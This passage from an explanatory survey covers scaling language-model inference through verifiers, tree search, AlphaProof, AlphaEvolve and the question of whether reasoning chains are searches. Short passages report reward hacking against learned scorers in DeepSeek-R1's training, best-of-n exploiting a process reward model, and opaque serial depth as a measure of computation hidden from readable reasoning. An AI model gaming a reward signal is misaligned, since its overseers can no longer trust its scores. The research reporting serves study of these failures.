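independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent models, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Reward models that learned from the same comparisons may well share many of their errors.

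### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Unit tests and similar checks give a pass or a fail instead of a graded score. They too can be wrong. A program that passes every test but still contains a bug is a false positive. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined how false positives affect whether a weak model, sampled until an output passes, could match a strong one.

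Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, correct answers always pass, and a wrong answer passes with probability *f*. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, accepted answers are correct 71% of the time. A stronger model that is right on 80% of its first attempts does better without a verifier, and the weaker model cannot catch up by drawing more samples. Stroebl and colleagues write that false positives limit accuracy whatever the compute budget. They also found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on single attempts and its false positive rate.

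With a pass/fail check, accuracy on one problem levels off instead of falling, because the check does not rank the answers that pass. Extra attempts can still do harm across a set of problems. If 1% of wrong answers pass, an accepted answer is correct 99% of the time on a problem with *p* = 0.5, but only 9% of the time on one with *p* = 0.001. Easy problems yield an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later acceptances are mostly false positives on hard problems. If submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing, it eventually becomes better to give up. False positives may also have other defects, such as poor coding style.

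Brown and colleagues used unit tests to measure coverage for code, so their figures may include some false positives. Formal proofs are much safer, because a proof checker accepts a wrong proof only if the checker has a fault. The formal statement may still differ from what its author meant, though. Learned verifiers are the least reliable of the three. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that using them to guide a search through partial solutions beats repeated sampling at small sample sizes but falls behind it at large ones.

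## What does tree search add to sampling whole answers?

Best-of-n sampling finishes every answer before scoring any of them. Tree search also scores partial answers, so a program can drop a bad start without generating the rest. This saves a lot of computation when the program can tell good steps from bad ones. Scores for a language model's steps are rarely that reliable. With equal computation, tree search has sometimes beaten best-of-n and sometimes lost to it. Its clearest successes are in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results.

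Suppose a solution takes five steps, the base policy gets each step right with probability ½, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A complete answer is then right with probability 1/32, so finding a correct one takes 32 answers on average, or 160 steps. Now suppose a perfect checker examines each step and the program redraws any that fail. Each step takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes 10. With *k* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the average number of steps drawn is

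$$\frac{k}{p^k}\ \text{ for whole answers}, \qquad \frac{k}{p}\ \text{ with a check after every step}$$

For ten steps at *p* = ½, that is 10,240 against 20.

Tree search keeps much of its advantage when the checker makes random errors. If the checker passes one wrong step in ten, an accepted step is right 91% of the time and an accepted five-step answer is right 62% of the time. With a checker of whole answers that had the same error rate, only 24% of accepted answers would be right, because the base policy writes 31 wrong answers for every right one. But a learned scorer tends to repeat its mistakes on similar steps, and a search that compares scores at every step has many chances to select steps the scorer rates too highly.

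### Monte Carlo tree search

Redrawing a step until it passes works for a pass/fail check. When scores are graded and uncertain, a step that looks poor may still turn out well, so the program has to divide its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that added hundreds of rating points to chess networks, does this by repeating four operations on a tree whose nodes are partial answers:

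1. Select: start at the root and follow the step with the highest selection score at each node, until reaching a node with no branches yet.
2. Expand: draw possible next steps from the policy and add them to the tree.
3. Evaluate: estimate how likely the new node is to lead to success.
4. Back up: include this estimate in the average value of every step on the path, and add one to each step's visit count.

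AlphaZero and its descendants select with a rule called PUCT. It gives step *a* the score

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far beyond that step, *P*(*a*) is the probability that the policy gives it, *n*(*a*) is the number of visits to the step, *N* is the number of visits to the node, and *c* sets how much to explore. With *N* = 16 and *c* = 1, three possible steps might look like this:

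| Step | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.40 |

The program follows B and reaches a new node with an estimated value of, say, 0.1. Backing this value up lowers B's average from 0.60 to 0.52 and its score to 0.69, so the program follows A in the next round.

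The prior *P* and the value estimate usually come from trained networks, so they are amortised, while comparing scores and backing up values are direct optimisation. The second term shrinks for steps that the search keeps visiting, so the averages increasingly outweigh the policy's prior.

### Nodes and step scores in language

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and most individual tokens don't affect whether the answer is right. Programs therefore use nodes larger than a single token. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes trees that grow one reasoning step at a time and others in which every node is a complete answer and each branch rewrites it. Smaller nodes allow finer guidance but create more branches to search.

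*DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during training, cuts solutions into chunks of 256 tokens. A solution of 16,384 tokens has 64 chunks, so even two options per chunk would give 2⁶⁴ paths, or about 18 billion billion. Longer chunks make the tree smaller, but in tests they made the search less likely to find a correct path.

The scores for these nodes can come from a process reward model, a network trained to judge each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model judges only the finished answer. Early process reward models learned from people's labels on individual steps. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found a public dataset of such labels largely ineffective for a PaLM 2 model. The labelled solutions came from GPT-4, and even best-of-n easily exploited the scorer trained on them.

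Snell and colleagues trained a network to predict the value of a partial solution, using rollouts to estimate that value. A rollout completes the partial solution so that the program can check the final answer. If 4 out of 16 rollouts from the same point succeed, the partial solution gets a value of 0.25. This value measures how often the base policy succeeds from that point, which isn't quite the same as whether the last step was valid. A valid step can get a low value if the policy rarely continues correctly from it, and a mistaken step can get a high value if the policy usually corrects the mistake.

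A program also has to combine the step scores into one score for the path. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum, product, sum and average as common choices. Four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have a minimum of 0.3, a product of 0.22 and an average of 0.75, so the average largely hides the weak step. The minimum and the product can never rise as the path grows, so a program can drop any path once it falls below the required score. Snell and colleagues got their best results using the last step's score alone.

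### From Tree of Thoughts to coding agents

Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the language model proposes several next steps and rates them itself, so the method needs no trained scorer. An ordinary search program keeps the few best branches, or follows one branch and backs out when its rating is low. In the same year, Feng and colleagues trained a separate value network to guide the search, which is closer to AlphaZero's approach.

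According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the first automated provers for the proof language Lean similarly paired a trained policy with a tree search that backtracked on failure. AlphaProof scaled up this approach. By 2026, researchers were also using tree search to direct coding agents. A single branch of such a search may be a change to a large software system, and testing that change can take up to an hour.

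### Comparisons at equal computation

Snell and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Their beam search drew *N* first steps, kept the 1/*M* of them with the highest process reward, drew *M* continuations of each, and repeated this until the solutions were complete. Unlike the beam search for routes described earlier, it maximises a separate score. They compared it with best-of-n at the same number of samples, up to 256, and used the same process reward model to choose the final answer.

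Beam search did much better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind best-of-n. The pattern depended on difficulty, which they defined by how often the base policy solved each problem:

- On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew.
- On the next two-fifths, it consistently beat best-of-n.
- On the hardest fifth, neither method made much progress.

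The decline on easy problems was probably overoptimisation. Some solutions from the search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The scorer was mostly accurate on easy problems, so Snell and colleagues suggest that further search mainly amplified its remaining errors. On harder problems, the base policy seldom found the answer by itself and benefited from guidance.

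They also tried looking ahead up to three steps before scoring each branch, which should make the scores more accurate. This generally did worst for a given budget. Looking ahead three steps uses four times as many samples per branch, so a budget of 256 samples allows only 64 branches.

Choosing the method according to problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with 16 samples, but that count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty. The models are now several generations old, but *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) confirmed with newer ones that the best method depends on the policy, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

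More recent work suggests that the spread of a model's answers matters too. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, treat search as dividing a budget between finding different approaches and refining the best one. Suppose a fraction α of *N* attempts goes on exploring. If the best approach succeeds with probability θ and a random attempt with probability θ̄, refinement wins when

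$$(1-\theta)^{(1-\alpha)N} < (1-\bar\theta)^N$$

With *N* = 16, θ = 0.3 and θ̄ = 0.1, refinement keeps its advantage as long as exploration takes no more than 11 attempts. If half of the model's attempts use the best approach, four attempts are enough to find it with a probability of at least 90%. If only one in ten uses it, finding it with the same probability takes 22 attempts, more than the 16 available. Refinement should therefore work better than independent sampling for models that concentrate on a few approaches, but worse for models that spread their attempts widely. The formula favours refinement because it assumes that the program can recognise the best approach once it appears.

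Choraria and colleagues compared tree search with 16 independent attempts on 1,024 hard mathematics problems, using eight versions of three models. Their search generated 32 short openings, kept the six that differed most, and used the rest of a 16-attempt budget to refine them. It refined a failed attempt either by branching where the model had been uncertain or by having the model criticise its work and try again. For models with only pretraining, the search did about as well as independent attempts or worse. It mostly matched or beat them for models with further training, which tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. Both kinds of refinement relied on knowing which attempts had failed, so they need a check on final answers.

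A tree search can also use up a fixed token budget before it completes a single answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two tree searches with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. One of them, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, was run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 mathematics problems. It produced no answer to 74% of the problems with 3,000 tokens and to 31% with 10,000. It needed many rollouts before its value estimates became informative.

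The other search merged branches whose text looked similar and permanently discarded the duplicates. It answered 67% of the same problems with a budget of 3,000 tokens, but it used only about 2,000 on average even with a budget of 10,000. With a smaller Llama model, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 grade-school problems. Its similarity threshold probably led it to merge distinct lines of reasoning.

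Token counts also don't measure waiting time. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Monte Carlo tree search generated fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate. But each rollout depends on the results of earlier ones, whereas best-of-n can draw all its samples at once. Kim and colleagues therefore ran several rollouts together, counting unfinished ones as visits in the PUCT formula to steer later rollouts towards other branches. Combined with stopping searches that seemed hopeless, this cut the 99th-percentile response time by a factor of up to 2.83.

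### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search for R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that they tried process reward models and tree search while developing the reasoning model R1, and gave up on both. They had three objections to process reward models. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, training against a learned scorer led to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to prevent this complicated the whole process.

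Their tree search followed AlphaZero. They prompted the model to divide its reasoning into marked steps, searched for answers using a value network to guide each step, trained both the model and the value network on the results, and repeated the cycle. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so they limited how far each node could expand, which could trap the model in local optima. They also found it hard to train a value network accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving the model.

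This is a negative result about using search to train a model. Guo and colleagues write that Monte Carlo tree search can still improve answers at run time if a good value network already exists, and that their failures do not prove the approach can't work. They instead trained R1 by rewarding complete reasoning chains that ended in the right answer. Sampling several chains and taking a majority vote still improved the finished model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, from 79.8% for a single chain to 86.7%.

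### AlphaProof and exact checking

Lean removes the main risk of searching against a faulty score. A mathematician writes a Lean proof by applying tactics, which are short commands that transform the remaining goals. Lean immediately rejects an invalid tactic, and a small trusted core checks the finished proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which combines Lean with a 3-billion-parameter network and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero. Each node is a state of the proof, and each branch is a tactic. The network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a version of PUCT selects where to search.

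AlphaProof adapts the method to proofs in several ways. Because the number of possible tactics is unlimited, it samples a few at each node and adds more at nodes it visits often. If two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps only one. This is much safer than merging text that merely looks similar, because Lean shows the exact state. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of which need proof, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because proving the others is useless if one can't be proved. Unlike a chess program, which must commit to each move, AlphaProof can return to any node until it finds a proof or its budget runs out.

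Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but AlphaProof must still rely on its learned value estimate to judge whether the tactic brings a proof closer. An error in that estimate wastes computation or causes AlphaProof to miss a proof, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, so more search carries little risk of a worse result.

Hubert and colleagues measured how much extra computation on TPUs, Google's AI chips, improved results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

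| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long raised the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trains at run time. A language model writes many variants of the problem, and AlphaProof updates its weights by trying to prove or disprove them. This training amortises over a family of problems built around one target. AlphaProof found its three solutions at the 2024 Olympiad this way, each after two or three days of training.

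Training the network before use made the search more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, and earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more simulations.

### AlphaEvolve and whole programs as nodes

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, largely avoids the problem of scoring partial answers, because every candidate is a complete program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the results. Only high-scoring programs that work correctly go back into the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), and the selection also preserves some variety. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM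 Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that all of this happens at run time, with no training on the target problem.

Like Monte Carlo tree search, evolutionary search has an advantage over best-of-n because later candidates build on the best earlier ones. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, to tighten the known limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, which then ran for about five hours on one graphics card to produce a bound. Results improved when each new program started from the best solution its parent had found.

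The score could still have been wrong, because computers round decimal numbers and a small rounding error could look like a better bound. The researchers converted the final solution to fractions and recalculated the bound exactly. A search can use a fast, slightly unreliable score if a stricter check of the result follows.

### Arbor

The search policy, the rule that decides what to try next, can matter as much as the decision to search. *ARBOR* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) isolated the policy's effect by keeping everything else the same. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to make a DeepSeek model run faster on four AMD chips. The Arbor system keeps a tree of possible improvements, which began with 17 targets in five categories. After each change, it runs the full benchmark and undoes the change if performance falls.

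The experiment compared four policies, each in four runs of 12 hours. All four used the same agent, tools and tree, and the agent could see all earlier results.

| Policy | What to try next | Average speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Finish one category before starting another | 26.4% |
| Bandit | Category with the best score, updated after each result | 30.1% |
| Swarm | Several targets at once, in parallel | 33.4% |
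| Agent-driven | Whatever the agent chooses | 14.0% |

The bandit's score resembles PUCT. It multiplies a category's estimated value by its success rate so far and adds a bonus for categories with few attempts. In one run, the search switched after repeated failures in the category with the highest estimated value to one with a third of that value, where a single change gained 19.4%. Prakriya and colleagues replayed the run with different bonuses, including none, and the search switched at the same point each time, so the switch was due to learning from failures rather than to the exploration bonus.

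When the agent chose its own targets, it tended to abandon a target when the work became difficult and start on an unrelated one. Its gains ranged from 6.6% to 19.1%, while the bandit's four runs finished within 1.1 percentage points of one another. All the agent-driven runs eventually reached 30%, after 16 to 30 hours. The comparison held time constant rather than tokens, and the swarm used about three times as many tokens as a single agent. It also covered only one agent and one task, and a stronger agent might choose targets better.

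Arbor also shows that partial scores can mislead. One rewritten component ran twice as fast in isolation but cut the speed of the whole system by 38%, because its output no longer suited the next component. A search that scored components separately would have kept this change and built on it. Another change helped in three runs and hurt in a fourth, where earlier changes had altered the memory layout.

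### When tree search is worth the cost

Tree search needs, above all, reliable scores for partial answers. A survey by Wei and colleagues reports gains of 10% to 40% over a model's single most likely answer in mathematics and programming, where programs can verify the result, but only marginal gains in open-ended writing. Because a single answer takes less compute than search, these figures don't show whether search beats best-of-n with the same compute. Checking must also use little enough compute to leave most of the budget for exploration, and the survey suggests spending about 20% to 30% on evaluation.

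Tree search also needs a manageable number of branches. AlphaProof limits them by sampling from a trained policy and merging identical states, while Arbor starts with a short list of targets. Pruning too much permanently removes the right answer, as happened in the search that merged similar text.

Finally, individual steps must matter to the outcome. If each of five steps succeeds 99% of the time, sampling whole answers takes an average of 5.26 steps per correct solution, and checking every step reduces this only to 5.05. The checks would probably take more computation than they save.

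## Is a long reasoning chain a search?

A reasoning chain can contain a search, but length alone does not make it one. In best-of-n sampling and tree search, an outside program lists the candidates and a separate score ranks them. A model that reasons in text has no such program or score. It writes one token after another, and any proposing, rejecting or choosing of options happens in its own forward passes. Small models trained on written searches learn to search. Larger reasoning models often write something that looks like a search, but in a detailed test on a board game, their choices depended almost entirely on the first step of that apparent search.

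### Three readings

A chain might help a model in three ways:

- It may supply extra serial computation. A calculation with many dependent steps may not fit into one forward pass. Writing down intermediate results lets the model continue in later passes, as a person does on paper with long multiplication. This doesn't require any candidates.
- It may be a search written out in text. The model tries an option, works out where it leads, and goes back to try another if the result is poor.
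- It may be a learned habit of searching. Training has taught the model which options to try first, when to give up on one and when to stop. The method is then amortised, but its use on each case is still direct, because the model compares candidates for that case.

All three descriptions can fit the same chain, but they predict different things. If chains only supply computation, their benefit should depend on how many dependent steps a problem has, and chains without abandoned options should work just as well. If a chain is a search, the final choice should depend on the results at the end of each branch. If a chain is a learned habit, it should show traces of its training, such as the same order of exploration and the same mistakes, and should work poorly on problems that need another strategy.

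### Serial depth

Some calculations have no known shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors are unknown, and repeating this on the result a thousand times. As far as anyone knows, the squarings have to happen one after another, so extra processors barely help.

As in the chess networks, the number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can take in sequence before it writes a token. Reading more text doesn't raise the limit, because information moves up through the layers and towards later tokens, but never back down. Writing a token lets the calculation continue, because the token comes out of the top layer and is fed back in at the bottom. A 50-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore do a calculation about 50,000 layers long. But with a vocabulary of 131,072, each token carries at most 17 bits back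 to the bottom layer.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) turns this idea into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. For one forward pass of a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and *D* activations per token, it grows in proportion to

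$$L\,(\log T + \log D)$$

The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so a sum of 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calculates the depth of Gemma3-1B, a small Google model. One of the two main parts of each layer has a depth of at most 28: 10 to combine 1,152 inputs, 2 for a nonlinear function, 13 to combine 6,912 intermediate values and 3 to finish.

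A model's design can greatly change its opaque serial depth. If a model can store activations in a memory, read them back and process them further, this depth has no limit. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, which refines its text over repeated rounds, with the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. The upper bound on opaque serial depth is 21,235 for the ordinary model. For DiffusionGemma, it is 28.6 times as high if people can't interpret what passes from one round to the next, but only 1.1 times as high if they can.

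Serial depth limits what a model can work out without writing out intermediate steps, but this limit doesn't show what the model uses those steps for. Repeated squaring, for example, needs many serial steps but no search.

### A search written as text

In the numbers game Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. In condensed form, the search runs:

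```
2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
    3 + 10 = 13   misses
    10 − 3 = 7    misses
Back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
    5 + 6 = 11    misses
    6 − 5 = 1     misses
Back to 2, 3, 5
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
    5 + 5 = 10    solved
```

The first calculation gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused, and both ways of using it miss the target. The search then backtracks to the original numbers and tries another operation. A tidy solution would contain only the last two calculations.

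In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether dead ends help a model learn. They trained a language model with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 traces like this one, for problems with four numbers. Twelve simple search programs produced the traces and reached the target in 57% of them. A second model learned from solutions without dead ends to all 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on solutions without dead ends solved 25.73%, although the first had seen far fewer correct answers.

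The search model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from. But those programs calculate exactly, while the model has to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per trace. It kept its advantage on targets that never appeared in training. This is good evidence of direct optimisation on individual cases, because the model checks each result in its trace against the target in the prompt, so a new target redirects the search without retraining.

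The model learned how to search, but it did not simply copy one program. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a program that follows one branch to the end before trying the next (alignment score 0.57). Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further by rewarding correct solutions. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

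### Backtracking or starting again

A search trace is much longer than a correct solution alone, so the search model also used more computation per problem. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models on either search traces or correct solutions only, and let the solution-only models make repeated attempts until the total computation was equal. Answers in these games are trivial to check, so they counted a solution-only model as successful if any attempt was right.

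Repeated attempts consistently beat backtracking in Countdown, but backtracking consistently won in hard Sudoku puzzles, which start with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. One likely reason is that a Countdown solution has three operations, whereas an attempt at Sudoku has to fill about 60 cells and so has many more chances to go wrong.

Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown model that backtracked had inherited the inefficiencies of the program it learned from, making many mistakes on the same problems where the program did. The model trained only on solutions solved most problems within ten attempts, and the set it solved was noticeably different from the backtracking model's. This pattern is what we would expect if the backtracking model had learned a habit of searching. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but did not clearly beat repeated attempts.

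The other weakness was that the model wrote down too much. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the training traces, the model still searched and did about as well as repeated attempts, so it could evidently do that step in its activations. Shortening a trace also reduces attention computation by a larger proportion than it reduces length, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A chain of 4,000 tokens requires about four times as much attention computation as four separate attempts of 1,000 tokens.

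### Search trees from a board game

The models in these experiments learned from traces written by search programs. General reasoning models learn from more varied text and from reinforcement learning, so their chains need not follow any search algorithm. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a search algorithm in the chains that models produced while playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

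Chen and colleagues ran a tournament in which 27 models played 1,404 games. The makers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provide only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the other 14. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves explicitly considered in it. A person also converted 140 of the traces, and the two versions of each tree had an average similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical.

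Models that considered more moves won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also won more at a higher reasoning setting, where it produced larger trees. Greater depth did not seem to explain the wins. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.00 to 3.48 moves, depending on the model, with both players' moves counted. Earlier research estimated four to six for people. In a regression across models, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate (*p* = 0.0025), but depth was not a significant predictor once breadth was held fixed (*p* = 0.82).

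The comparison with people is rough because the earlier research inferred human search from the moves people made, while the models' search trees come from what the models wrote. Fourteen models are also too few to rule out a modest effect of depth, especially since those that looked further ahead tended to consider more first moves too.

Chen and colleagues then asked which way of using the tree best predicted the move a model played. They scored positions with a formula *h* that counts patterns such as three pieces in a line, and gives more weight to pieces near the centre. Then they fitted four rules for turning these scores into a choice. The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move. The myopic rule scores only the positions right after the first moves in the trace. The full-tree rule starts from the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player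 picks the best continuation. The discount rule mixes the last two. When the opponent is about to move, it gives a position *s* the value

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where *s′* ranges over the positions after each reply in the trace. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule.

Suppose a trace considers moves A and B. The position after A scores 3, but the opponent's reply lowers it to −2. The position after B scores 2, and the reply lowers it to 1. Each rule turns these values into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials:

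| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Full tree | −2 | 1 | 5% |

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the trace, so the traces contained information about the choice. In the earlier research on people, the rule that searched ahead predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

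A model can play sensibly like this because a good scoring rule can partly replace looking ahead. An opponent with three in a line will probably win next move, and a player who recognises the pattern doesn't need to simulate that move. The stronger models gave more weight to the opponent's threats. Ignoring deep lines may also be reasonable if a model often misjudges the positions they lead to. Daw and colleagues gave a similar explanation for rats that stop looking ahead, which is that each step of a search adds error.

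### Unsystematic exploration

A search through text also has to keep track of what it has already tried. Countdown with four numbers has 1,152 possible paths. If only one reaches the target, a search that never repeats a path finds it after about 577 attempts on average. A search that picks paths at random without recording them needs 1,152 on average, and it can never show that a problem has no solution.

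*LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma et al., 2025) tested this ability with programming problems that models had to work through without running any code. The shortest tasks need roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the middle group 100,000 and the longest a million. GPT-5 answered 84.2%, 48.3% and 27.8% of them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 66.1%, 29.1% and 17.6%. Accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. These scores somewhat understate accuracy, because Ding and colleagues discarded any problem that either model solved five times out of five at the longest setting.

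They looked more closely at QwQ, an open reasoning model. In one task, the model had to find a word in a grid of letters by moving between neighbouring cells, which requires backtracking but no arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily as the words got longer, and the model rarely succeeded with words of about 20 letters. In one trace, it kept checking the same two paths without trying others.

Across the benchmark, GPT-5 classified 89.2% of QwQ's wrong answers as involving a backtracking failure and 71.1% as involving forgetting or misreading earlier information. The first figure is less surprising given that a trace counted as a backtracking failure if the model did not adequately explore the alternatives, which is true of many wrong answers almost by definition. Ding and colleagues also give no matching figure for correct answers, which may contain some of the same failures. *Reasoning LLMs are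 Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes similar problems in several other models, including redundant exploration and conclusions that did not follow from what the models had explored.

Extending Qwen3-8B's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens gave it more room to write but changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Changing GPT-5's reasoning setting from medium to high raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on the shortest tasks and 5.8 on the longest.

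### The dispute over puzzle collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain level of complexity. They tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to zero on all four, and near that point the models began to write shorter chains even though they had tokens left. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

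Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that writing out every move ran into the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did much better on the Tower of Hanoi when they could answer with a program that prints the moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the tests included only solvable puzzles. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so output limits can't explain all the failures.

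The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because a simple rule gives the correct move at every point, so a player who knows the rule does not need to compare alternatives. The puzzle instead tests long, accurate execution. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. Accuracy on long solutions can therefore fall sharply even when the model has learned the correct method.

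The result is also weak evidence of how hard a problem newer models can solve. By November 2026, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could cite a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean as an example of recent progress. The gradual decline that Ding and colleagues measured in GPT-5 describes the weakness better than a sudden collapse does, though their models also predate the strongest systems of late 2026.

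### When more reasoning stops helping

Longer reasoning can make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, constructed tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned longer. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant detail as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models were better at ignoring such details, but tended to apply familiar solutions to problems that only resembled well-known ones. The tasks were designed to expose these failures, so they don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use.

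A long reasoning chain resembles a search with an imperfect score because the model has to evaluate its own intermediate conclusions, and further reasoning may lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one that it scores higher. Unlike in best-of-n, an early mistake also stays in the text and can influence everything that follows.

Kelly and colleagues at Google studied a different limit, using questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and each group was built from a question that at least one recent model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

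Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that reasoning in text can rearrange what the network has taken from an image, but can't easily recover a detail the network missed or misread.

Failures on another visual benchmark fit this explanation. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. Of these, 53% were caused by errors in perceiving what was visible, 41% by errors in inferring what was not directly visible, and only 5% by errors in abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

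### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

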